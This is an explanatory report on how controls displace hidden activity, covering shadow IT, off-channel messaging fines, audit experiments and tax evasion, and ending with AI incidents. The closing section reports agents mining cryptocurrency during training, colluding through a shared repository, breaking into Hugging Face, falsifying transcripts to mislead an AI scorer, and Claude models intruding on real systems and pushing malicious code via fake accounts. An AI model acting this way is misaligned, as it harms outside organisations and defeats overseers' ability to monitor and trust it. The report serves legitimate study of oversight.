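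The technical problems included outdated software and poor connections to other systems. The staffing problems usually came from depending on one employee or an unreliable supplier. A recycling firm's truck-routing system had both kinds of problem, since its software platform soon became obsolete and its developer went bankrupt. The firm dropped the system without replacing it because it was planning a much larger one. At a mid-sized bank, a hidden system for distributing market data worked well and had many users, so the IT department kept it and took charge of it.

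The organizations therefore closed 15 of the 27 systems but replaced 11 of those. Trust made replacement easier. When an IT services company replaced an employee's homemade planning database, it asked him to help build the new system instead of punishing him, and he contributed what he knew.

Some of these patterns rest on only two or three systems, each usually described by one person. The researchers could study only systems that people were willing to discuss. They did not follow the organizations afterwards, so nobody knows whether staff who lost a system secretly built another.

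### When unit-run systems succeed

Another group of researchers asked 29 senior IT managers for examples of technology run by business units, both good and bad. They obtained 42 cases, some of them single systems and others general arrangements, of which the managers judged 29 successful and 13 unsuccessful. The researchers then looked for combinations of four conditions that always went with success or failure:

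- the business unit had agreed the system with the IT department;
- the system served one unit and had few connections to others;
- it was simple and low-risk;
- it was temporary or experimental.

Systems agreed with the IT department succeeded if they were also either local or simple. Systems without that agreement succeeded if they met all three of the other conditions. Hidden systems meant to be permanent failed if they were simple or served the whole organization.

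IT managers judged all 27 cases that had the IT department's agreement to be successes, but only two of the 15 that didn't. Their judgments may be biased, because they have reason to think well of projects that consulted them and, like security teams, they hear mostly about the hidden systems that go wrong.

The failures were nevertheless serious. At one company, the head of a business unit hired an outside supplier to build a core system without involving the IT department, hoping to save money and avoid arguments about security. The project collapsed after a year and a half and lost several million euros. Elsewhere, an employee built a tool that his unit came to depend on. Before leaving, he programmed a time lock into it, and he then demanded money to support it.

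One of the two hidden successes was a tablet app for a large customer project. The IT department had proposed an expensive custom system connected to the company's main software, but the unit needed an app only for the length of the project, so it bought a standard cloud service. The IT department found out three months later. A ban would have prevented the failed core system and the time lock, but also this app.

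### Fines for private messages

The largest enforcement campaign against unapproved channels concerned text messages. American brokers and investment advisers must keep records of certain business communications. When an employee discusses a deal in a private messaging app, the message is on a phone that the firm does not archive, and a regulator who later investigates the deal may never see it. Lawyers call such messages "off-channel".

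BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* quotes the SEC's totals up to its 2024 financial year: charges against more than 100 firms since December 2021, and more than $2 billion in penalties, over $600 million of it in that financial year. The SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) announced one of the largest groups of settlements, and its *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) announced a smaller one. The firms in both groups admitted the facts, unlike Rollins and Dell.

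Firms in the 2025 group also had to hire compliance consultants to review their policies on electronic communications, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*. In both groups, firms that reported themselves paid less.

The SEC charged the firms, but employees decide whether to send a message. In the two-channel model, a fine on the firm changes an employee's choice only if the firm passes some of the penalty on to her or makes the recorded channel easier to use. The size of the fines is therefore weak evidence of their effect.

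Lawyers who advise these firms think the fines worked. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign boosted firms' compliance efforts, and A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* (2025) suggests that the last firms to settle had already made many of the expected reforms. A legal review by Holland & Knight (2025) quotes the view that the best measure of success is how the initiative "has changed industry behavior". That is the right test, but new policies and software only show that firms made an effort, and none of these lawyers counted off-channel messages to see whether behavior had changed.

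Record-keeping problems remained. FINRA (2025), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, covered the subject again in its December oversight report. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists inadequate supervision of texts and personal email among the findings.

### What British banks reported

The most detailed figures come from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 11 wholesale banks, which serve companies and other financial institutions. Its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) found that all 11 had improved their processes over the previous two years. Three reported no breaches of their own policies in the past 12 months, but the other eight recorded a total of 178, including 131 at just three of those eight.

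People at director grade or above were involved in 41% of the breaches. The FCA did not say what share of the banks' staff were that senior, so we can't conclude that they broke the rules more often than junior staff. But the 41% figure makes it harder to blame the problem on new employees who hadn't read the policy.

The FCA warned that a high count may reflect good detection. Suppose employees at a bank send 1,000 business messages on private channels in a year and the bank catches 2% of them, or 20. The bank then buys better monitoring software and trains its staff. The next year employees send 400 such messages, but the bank catches 10%, or 40. Recorded breaches have doubled while the number of messages has fallen by 60%. At the three banks that reported no breaches, staff may have followed the rules, or the banks may have missed the breaches.

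Two banks partly avoided this problem by looking for employees who used the approved apps much less than their peers did. Low use might mean that these employees were talking to clients somewhere else. A controller might similarly question a laboratory whose cluster bill suddenly fell to zero. But an employee who prefers telephone calls could also look suspicious, so low use is only a reason to ask questions.

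Penalties for individual employees seem to have been mild. Banks said they could limit bonuses, delay promotions or dismiss people, but the FCA found no evidence that they had used the most severe penalties. The FCA relied on the banks' own data and did not inspect anyone's phone.

### The penalty falls again

American enforcement has since weakened. In March 2026 SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said the agency would no longer prioritize cases based only on off-channel messages, Nicodemus (2026) reported. In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), the president of ICI, the fund industry's trade body, called the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate" and asked for rules that better fit modern technology.

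Brokers must still keep communications relating to their "business as such", a phrase that the firm Arete challenged in court as unconstitutionally vague. The judge let the record-keeping charge proceed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In July the SEC's agenda listed an October proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported. The agency has refused to soften earlier settlements for firms that wanted the better terms of later settlements, as Holland & Knight (2025) noted in a December review.

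If fear of fines kept employees on recorded channels, private messaging should increase now that the risk has fallen. It may not increase if firms have made the approved apps convenient enough that employees prefer them. But firms and regulators may also look less hard for private messages, in which case known breaches could fall even as private messaging grows.

### Making the approved channel worth using

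The British banks made it easier to comply by approving more messaging apps, giving client-facing staff work phones and setting up a helpline for questions about which channels to use. Some chose brightly coloured work phones so that trading-floor supervisors could see at a glance whether someone was using a personal one.

An approved channel can still be worse than the private one. Some banks had problems such as outages and missing data with the outside companies that recorded their messages, and one transcription service was largely inaccurate. The FCA noted that poor service can discourage employees from using recorded channels. In the two-channel model, poor service would make each metered unit more burdensome to use and push use towards the unmetered channel, even if policy and penalties stayed the same.

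One of the 42 cases shows how an organization can keep the benefits of a hidden service. A small outside supplier had been working directly with several business units, solving problems that the IT department had neglected. The units liked the supplier because it was quick and cheap. But nobody had told the IT department, and the supplier's faulty connections to other systems and weak security led to high costs later. The company then brought the supplier into the IT department, where staff could check its work before it caused problems.

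At another company, a customer database that began as shadow IT became an approved service. The IT department improved it and connected it properly to other systems, and business units could still build their own reports and workflows, with professional help. They now release changes 12 times a month, compared with two or three times a year for the company's main business software. The units would have had little reason to reveal the database if they had expected to lose that speed.

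It is harder to say whether licensed AI tools replace personal accounts. The survey of 48,000 people discussed earlier implies that some people use both. An employee might use the company's chatbot for client documents and her own account for a feature the company's version lacks. The survey asked about use at a single point in time, so it can't show whether personal use fell after employers bought licences. A software supplier's count of active licences couldn't show this either, because it could rise while personal use stayed the same.

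Approving a tool also does not guarantee that people will use it safely. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reports that three Samsung engineers submitted confidential source code, defect-detection algorithms and a meeting transcript to ChatGPT within about 20 days of the company allowing its use in 2023. Samsung responded with a blanket ban. The engineers were not using shadow IT, because Samsung had approved the tool, but the company lacked control over the data they entered.

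### The model of prohibition

Bello and Hastings also built a model whose best-known result is that a ban leaves risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this result as a reason to think that bans alone do not solve the problem. The result depends almost entirely on how the model defines a ban.

The model concerns employees who use their own AI accounts for work. It starts with published frameworks for managing AI risk and assumes that an organization can enforce only a quarter of their protection on accounts it does not own. This leaves a gap of 0.77, where 1 would mean no enforceable protection at all. The organization can then add up to seven kinds of technical control, such as software that blocks AI websites or stops confidential files from leaving the network. If c is the share of the seven controls in use, then

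gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9c)

| Controls in use | c | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.77 |
| One | 1/7 | 0.67 |
| Three | 3/7 | 0.47 |
| All seven | 1 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written policy with no technical controls, so c is zero and the gap stays at its starting value. The formula doesn't account for how employees respond to the policy, so it would still give a gap of 0.77 if a ban persuaded half of them to close their personal accounts. A company that banned and blocked AI websites would have at least one control in use, so it belongs in a different row of the table.

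The model can't compare a ban with an approved alternative either. Bello and Hastings recommend training and an approved tool, but left both out of the calculation because they had no defensible way to put numbers on them. When they varied the starting assumption, the gap before any controls ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. It always fell as controls were added, because the formula subtracts something for every control. They acknowledge that the model shows a direction and does not measure an effect.

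Their argument for why bans fail is more persuasive than the calculation. If people use personal tools because the official ones are slow or missing, a ban leaves the need in place and gives them a reason to hide how they meet it. But the one Australian organization that blocked unapproved tools early and reported no shadow AI is weak evidence that enforcement may still matter.

### Finding agents and telling their users

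Blocking also requires knowing what to block, which is difficult when an employee can write an AI agent in a few dozen lines of code. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that scans a laptop every hour for unapproved agents.

The Agent Detector paper argues that an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify it. An agent typically keeps a connection open to an online service and runs commands on the computer, but so does a lot of ordinary software. One test changed only the service that three of the agents contacted, replacing the AI model with something like a library of software packages. A rule that looked only at connections and commands flagged nine of 12 agents, but also all three harmless variants and a routine software installation. Agent Detector therefore checks which service a program contacts, along with configuration files and installed software.

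In the main test, it found all 12 agents in most of the five runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11. These scores are flattering for several reasons:

- The agents were artificial scripts that contacted real services with invalid passwords, and the test used one laptop.
- The detector found two of the 12 in only three runs out of five.
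- Earlier versions had missed four of the agents and flagged one harmless program. Canale and Soulis corrected the detector and then tested it on the same cases.
- With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 100%.

The detector completely missed three more agents: one that reached its AI model through an intermediary the detector didn't recognize, one that finished its work in five seconds, and one that ran inside a virtual Linux machine on the same laptop.

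Timing is a more general problem. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on the laptop's temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. For the providers tested, entries in that record expired within five minutes, and sometimes within one. If an agent keeps a connection open for an hour, the detector can identify it only during the first few minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss it. In the main test, scans began seconds after each agent started.

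When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user the company's AI policy and asks for an acknowledgment. The notice reappears after each scan that still finds the agent. Canale and Soulis chose not to block agents because they expect blocked employees to switch to personal devices, where the company would see even less. They also think most users mean well and may not know about the policy, which fits the earlier finding that many employees who break IT standards don't realize it. Companies that want to block an agent can use other existing software.

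The notice has drawbacks. Hourly scans can build up a record of when each employee works with an agent, so the company needs to limit who can see the data and how long it keeps them. An employee tired of the notices could move her work to a private laptop, as she might if the company blocked the agent. Canale and Soulis have not yet tried the detector across a workforce, so they don't know whether people who see the notice stop using the agent, ask for approval or hide it better.

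The evidence for the other controls is mostly observational too. Companies chose which systems to keep, and regulators fined firms because of their past conduct, so the organizations that received a control differed from those that did not. Agent Detector would allow a better test because it has a silent mode that records agents without showing a notice. A company could run it silently everywhere for a month, then turn on the notice in randomly chosen departments. The company would also need an anonymous survey about personal devices, since the detector would record an agent moved to a private laptop as gone.

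## Randomised audits and natural experiments

The strongest evidence on whether a control reduces misconduct or moves it elsewhere comes from research on village roads, city budgets, customs duties and company taxes. None of this research measured a department's hidden reserves, but it can separate cause from coincidence, which case files and trends can't do. In some of the studies, audits were assigned at random. In a *natural experiment*, a rule instead exposes some people to a control but not others like them.

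### Audits that reduced theft

In 2003, 608 villages in Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a government grant of about $8,800, more than its annual budget. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) arranged for 283 of them, in randomly chosen subdistricts, to be told before building started that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages still had about a 4% chance of an audit.

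The villages had to account for every rupiah, so any stolen money had to appear in their reports as a cost they had not incurred. To detect these false costs, engineers dug ten core samples from each road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is lost during honest construction. He could then compare what each village said it had spent with what its road had probably cost.

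Missing spending averaged 27.7% in the villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in those with one. The audits therefore prevented nearly a third of the losses, although the estimate is imprecise. The estimated fall was 4.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis and 9.1 in another that included walls and culverts. The auditors made their final visits after the engineers had finished measuring, so the threat of an audit probably caused most of the reduction.

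Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. In Becker's terms, the certainty of an audit did not make punishment certain. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report.

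The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. A household survey found that audits raised the chance of having a paid job on the project by about 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and 14 points for relatives of the project's head. On average, 30% of households had such a job. Olken considered favouritism the likelier explanation, though he did not consider it proven. Officials may instead have hired relatives because they work harder, but he found no similar increase for other well-connected villagers, and relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

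A rough calculation suggests that this favouritism cancelled only a small part of the gain. About 30% of the households surveyed were related to village officials and 6% to the project's head, so the extra jobs went to about

(0.30 × 8) + (0.06 × 14) ≈ 3.2% of households

That is about a ninth of the households with jobs. Unskilled labour accounted for a fifth of spending on the roads, so the extra relatives received roughly 2% of the money. Even if all their pay was wasted, the loss would offset only about a quarter of the 8.5-point gain, and they presumably did some work.

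Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay, but not about the depth of the gravel. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper with the same title as Olken's, reports that involving villagers reduced missing spending only where no audit was planned. People may check less when they expect auditors to do it, so an official control can weaken an informal one.

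Brazil has run random audits on a much larger scale. Since 2003 its comptroller-general has used a public lottery to choose municipalities, and by February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before, and found that corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. Officials were diverting about 30% of the audited money, so the difference is roughly 2.4 percentage points.

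The effect is smaller than in Java partly because the comparison is different. Both groups of Brazilian mayors faced the same chance of a future audit, but only one group had been audited before. News of other audits also reduced corruption, by 7.5% for each additional audited neighbouring municipality in places with local media.

Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, rather than to fear of losing an election or to honest mayors replacing corrupt ones. That figure depends on the assumptions in their model of how mayors behave. But mayors did have reason to fear legal action, because a past audit made it 20% more likely that they would face a police crackdown, a conviction or something similar. Ordinary mismanagement did not decrease, so the audits don't seem to have worked by teaching better administration.

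The Brazilian study measures corruption from the auditors' own reports, with no separate check like the core samples. If mayors had learned where auditors look, recorded corruption would have fallen further than actual corruption. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it. The comptroller-general also chooses at random which projects to inspect within each municipality, so a mayor can't easily predict which contracts auditors will check.

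### When the watched figure improves and the total does not

In the late 1980s the Philippines hired private inspectors to check the value of imports before they left certain countries. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers who wanted to underpay duty split their goods into small batches or understated their value. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. But it still exempted goods going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials without paying duty. Some importers diverted these goods to the domestic market.

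The inspections covered only nine countries, so Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, could use imports from everywhere else as a comparison:

| Share of imports by value | Inspected countries, before → after | Other countries, before → after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% | −1.4 points |
| Shipments to export zones | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% | +3.7 points |

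His main statistical estimates, which weight each country and product by its earlier imports, are a fall of 1.7 points in small shipments and a rise of 2.7 points in shipments to the zones. The share of the apparent gain that was offset is therefore

2.7 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 160%

The combined change was a rise of 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.3, so it doesn't establish that evasion increased. The true change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 3.5. Some firms may also have avoided duty legally by moving their factories into a zone. But Yang could not observe goods that bypassed customs altogether, so he may have missed some displacement.

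The government lost money in either case. By Yang's estimate, it collected about $22 million more in duty on small shipments over 15 months but lost $33 million through the zones. It also paid $28 million for the extra inspections. Including some smaller items, the net loss was about $37 million.

In the two-channel model, raising the charge always reduced true use. Yang's model explains how a control can increase evasion instead. It adds a fixed cost for each method of evasion, such as the cost of setting up a front company in an export zone. A method that is expensive to start but cheap to run may be unattractive until the government closes off an easier one.

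Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty and evades a share s of it. The costs below are invented, in thousands of dollars:

- Splitting shipments costs 100s² before the reform and 200s² after it.
- Using an export zone costs 20 to set up, plus 62.5s².

Before the reform, the importer does best by splitting shipments and evading half the duty. This saves her 50 and costs 25, for a net gain of 25, while the zone would gain her at most 20. After the reform, splitting shipments would gain her only 12.5, so she pays to enter the zone. She evades 80% of the duty there because each additional dollar is cheaper to hide.

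An importer who owes only $40,000 would never recover the cost of entering the zone. He keeps splitting shipments but cuts his evasion from 20% to 10%. With these numbers, importers switch to the zone if they owe more than about $85,000. The control therefore works on small evaders but backfires with large ones.

The Philippine data fit this pattern, since displacement was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. The link with tariffs also makes it less likely that importers only wanted to avoid inspection delays.

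A government could instead reduce the motive for bribery by cutting tariffs. *Displacing corruption*, a study of a tariff liberalization programme, associates lower tariffs with a 60% fall in bribes paid to evade them. But the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%, and bribes shifted from those that suited both sides to those that officials extorted, because officials still wanted the income when importers had less reason to pay.

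Displacement can also happen within a single form. In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had reported less revenue than it had calculated from customers' purchase reports, credit card sales, customs data and bank records. It asked them to correct their old tax returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns before and after the notices.

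The design is convincing even though the authority did not choose companies at random, because companies that received no notice almost never amended old returns. The years in question were also over, so companies could change only what they reported, not how much they had sold or bought.

Between 11% and 19% of companies amended their returns, depending on the year. Those that raised their reported revenue after learning the authority's figure added 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and many matched the figure exactly. When the notice gave no figure, they added only 36 cents. For each extra dollar of revenue, they also reported another 96 cents of costs.

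The sample notice in the paper shows what this means for one company. The company had declared revenue of $190,500, but the authority's records showed $255,300, a discrepancy of $64,800. An average response would be:

extra revenue = 0.93 × 64,800 ≈ $60,300

extra costs = 0.96 × 60,300 ≈ $57,900

extra taxable profit ≈ $2,400

Companies gave 15% of profit to employees and paid 25% tax on the rest, so the authority would collect about $510. If the company had declared all the missing revenue without changing its reported costs, it would have owed almost $13,800. Across all the companies that amended, the notices brought in about $2 million, compared with about $23 million implied by the missing revenue.

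The added costs cancelled out 96% of the apparent gain in taxable income, though some of them may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that companies sometimes leave out both revenue and genuine costs, because a small business with an ordinary profit margin is less likely to attract an audit. But if companies were only correcting their returns honestly, it is hard to explain why the new costs matched the new revenue so closely, or why they most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which the tax authority could hardly verify.

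The manager of the water company's laboratory has the same opportunity. If the council reconciled the laboratory's budget report with its bank records, she would have to reveal all 600,000 of her fee money. She could still make the laboratory look poor by raising her estimate of the cost of repeating faulty tests, which would replace the hidden surplus with a larger cookie-jar reserve.

### When checks discourage the better procedure

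An audit can also discourage a practice the government wants to promote. Public bodies in Chile buy most goods and services through open auctions, but can sometimes give a contract directly to a supplier. The government had been promoting auctions because they are more competitive and transparent.

In 2011 and 2012 Chile's comptroller used a secret score, based largely on size, to help decide which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than similar bodies just below it. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Afterwards, the share of spending made through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower among bodies just above the cutoff, and the share made through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. The effect of an audit itself must be larger,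 since being above or below the cutoff made no difference to whether most bodies near it were audited, but the data are too noisy to estimate how much larger.

The auditors' checklist may explain this, because an auction involves more steps than a direct contract and each step is another chance to make a mistake. To compare the two procedures, the comptroller recorded every check in a further set of audits covering 105 contracts. Auditors made about 51 checks on each auction and about 19 on each direct contract. They found about 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and the difference in infractions remained after Gerardino and colleagues allowed for the size and type of purchase.

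An office could therefore improve its audit results without doing anything better. Suppose it awards ten similar contracts, six of them by auction. At these rates, auditors would find about 34 infractions. If the office awarded two of those six directly instead, the auditors would find about 29.

More than half of the additional direct contracts relied on the "emergency" exemption, and a claimed emergency is hard to disprove afterwards. More of the work went to small, local and existing suppliers. Prices rose 10% to 15% for a small group of standard goods that could be compared, but this may not apply to other purchases.

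Direct contracts are often lawful and appear in the official accounts, so they are not off-book spending, and the officers were not necessarily corrupt. Few of those surveyed expected formal penalties for mistakes like these, but two-thirds thought a reprimand very likely. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps in each procedure, or looking harder at the reasons officers give for avoiding an auction. Checking fewer steps in auctions might let some errors through, but auditors would no longer punish officers for choosing auctions.

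### Why the offset was a quarter in Java and nearly everything in Ecuador

| Setting | Gain on the watched measure | Share offset | What the alternative required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 8.5 points less spending missing | At most about a quarter | Giving relatives jobs on the road |
| Ecuador | $1 more revenue reported | 96% | Entering a larger cost on the same form |
| Philippines | 1.7 points fewer imports in small shipments | About 160% | Gaining access to an export zone |

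How closely the substitute matched the old method explains much of the difference between Java and Ecuador. In Ecuador, a dollar of false costs saved a company exactly as much tax as a dollar of hidden revenue, and took seconds to enter. In Java, a road job for a cousin was a poor replacement for stolen cash, because the cousin kept the wages and probably had to work for them. The export zones show that a substitute can attract a lot of evasion even when it is very different from the old method, as long as it is cheap to use after the initial expense.

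The effect of monitoring also depends on whether anyone checks the other ways to cheat. In Java the auditors examined both the books and the finished road, so officials gained little by stealing sand instead of gravel. Ecuador's tax authority had outside records for only some costs and needed a full audit to challenge the rest. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments in this position might let companies deduct only costs that are easy to verify. In the Philippines, shipments to export zones were exempt from the inspections.

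Researchers can detect displacement only if they have an independent measure of it. Olken needed the household survey to learn about the hiring of relatives, because his engineers measured the amount of rock in a road, which doesn't depend on who lays it. Researchers still disagree about what companies did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, partly because they have no such measure of managers' intentions.

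A company could adapt the engineers' method of estimating what went into a finished product. Before raising the price of its computing cluster, the water company could estimate how much computing the laboratory's reports require and compare that with the laboratory's cluster bills. If the bills later fell while the laboratory produced the same reports by the same methods, the company would have reason to check whether the laboratory was getting computing elsewhere.

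## Incidents and tests in which AI agents used resources outside their allotted channels

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME when a firewall flagged the training servers. Some of the processors assigned to training were mining cryptocurrency. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents that messaged each other through a software store or broke into other organizations' computers.

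An agent's allotted channel is usually a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where developers run the agent and limit the files, tools and networks it can reach.

### Training processors that mined cryptocurrency

ROME learned by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks by running commands in a sandbox. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, reports that the first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not the training curves. Early one morning, the firewall flagged attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

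The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team reconciled their times with its own records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the commands that led to it. The training curves were unlikely to reveal the mining, because it didn't complete any task and apparently didn't reduce the agent's reward.

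The processors were on the company's books the whole time, but their use was misdescribed, much like Siemens' payments to consultants. ROME also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic.

The team's paper says that mining took processors away from training and raised the team's costs, so the immediate effect was to leave less computing for ROME. Press accounts have said that the agent wanted more computing power, but the paper does not. Someone could in principle spend mined coins on computing, but the team doesn't mention any attempt to do so.

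The paper calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of an agent's free use of tools during reinforcement learning. An instrumental action normally helps to achieve a goal, but the team also says that neither action was requested or needed for the tasks, so the phrase describes the circumstances better than the cause. ROME may have reproduced mining commands from its training text and continued because the reward did not discourage it. ROME could also have installed a malicious software package that then started mining, and the traffic would still have coincided with ROME's commands. The logs may rule this out, but the team's account doesn't quote them.

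The account also omits how many episodes involved mining and how much processor time the mining used. The team responded by building practice tasks that contained temptations to breach security, along with examples of an agent completing them safely. The account doesn't include counts of mining before and after this change, so readers can't tell from it how well the change worked.

### A message board among isolated agents

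On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but the agents could all install software from one shared repository, whose design did not reliably hide one user's activity from another.

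Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had these tasks. These agents noticed traces of other agents in the repository and started leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

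Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and publicly acknowledged the intrusion three days later. On 21 July OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done.

The agents used the repository, an approved tool, for an unapproved purpose. They also used computing that OpenAI had never given them and that would not have appeared in its budget or inventory. They gained access to a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, ran code on it, and built shared tools for reaching the internet through it.

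The agents also pooled some of what OpenAI had granted them individually. One agent, acting as coordinator, often assigned others to be "recruiters", who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would help the group but might ruin their own tasks. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already lost its chance of a valid score. This resembles the laboratory's position in December, when money no longer much use for its original purpose is easy to divert. If OpenAI had charged each agent's spending to its assigned task, its records of these experiments would have been wrong.

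### How far the board resembled shadow IT

Some of the causes that Klotz and colleagues found in companies were also present here. The impossible tasks created a need that the approved tools could not meet, and nothing in the repository stopped agents from leaving each other messages. The board spread the way a convenient app spreads through an office, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours of the first message.

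But an employee with a private cloud account is usually trying to do her job, whereas most of what the agents shared on the board was about ways to cheat. She can also complain to the IT department. Many employees who break IT rules don't know about them, while the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Shadow IT is therefore a fairly good description of how the board began, but not of the break-in.

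### What the investigators inferred about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked the site storing the test data mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, so they already had the answers they needed. They did not submit the flags because they expected a second check, in which an AI model would read each agent's transcript and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. They hoped to use what they learned about the scoring to defeat that check.

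OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had inferred that there was one from the published paper on ExploitGym, and could apparently have passed by submitting the flags they had generated.

In the two-channel model, the imagined check worked like a penalty on one way of cheating, and the agents put their effort into others. They tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack, tamper with the scoring, and alter their transcripts. This looks like displacement, but it is a single episode, and nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks after telling them that no check existed.

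A wish to help other agents also seems to have mattered. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. In their reasoning, they often mentioned helping their peers and the value of the group's research. But these agents may already have been more inclined to cheat, since many had found the board while looking for a way to do so.

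The agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contained entries altered this way. The alterations the investigators saw were small trials, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in tampering. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to mislead the automatic scorer, not people.

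The conclusions about motive are based on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. This reasoning has some of the strengths of Dell's emails as evidence, because the agents tampered with their recorded actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. They apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it. But written reasoning may not fully show what produced an action, and the investigators could not run new trials on the main model involved.

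The investigation had other limits. Because the case was so large, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and restricted how much raw reasoning they could publish. Their remit did not cover the earlier message boards that OpenAI says its agents had used in training since May, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check the key findings of its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out and did not verify its claims.

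### When the developer was wrong about the boundary

Controllers can also be mistaken about which channels an agent has. In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models entered real organizations' systems without authorization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet before any of them acted.

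Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search was much more thorough than a survey, but a reviewer from the same model family might share some of the blind spots of the models it reviews.

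In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because AISI had granted the internet access, a list of permitted connections would not have revealed the problem, which was how the model used it.

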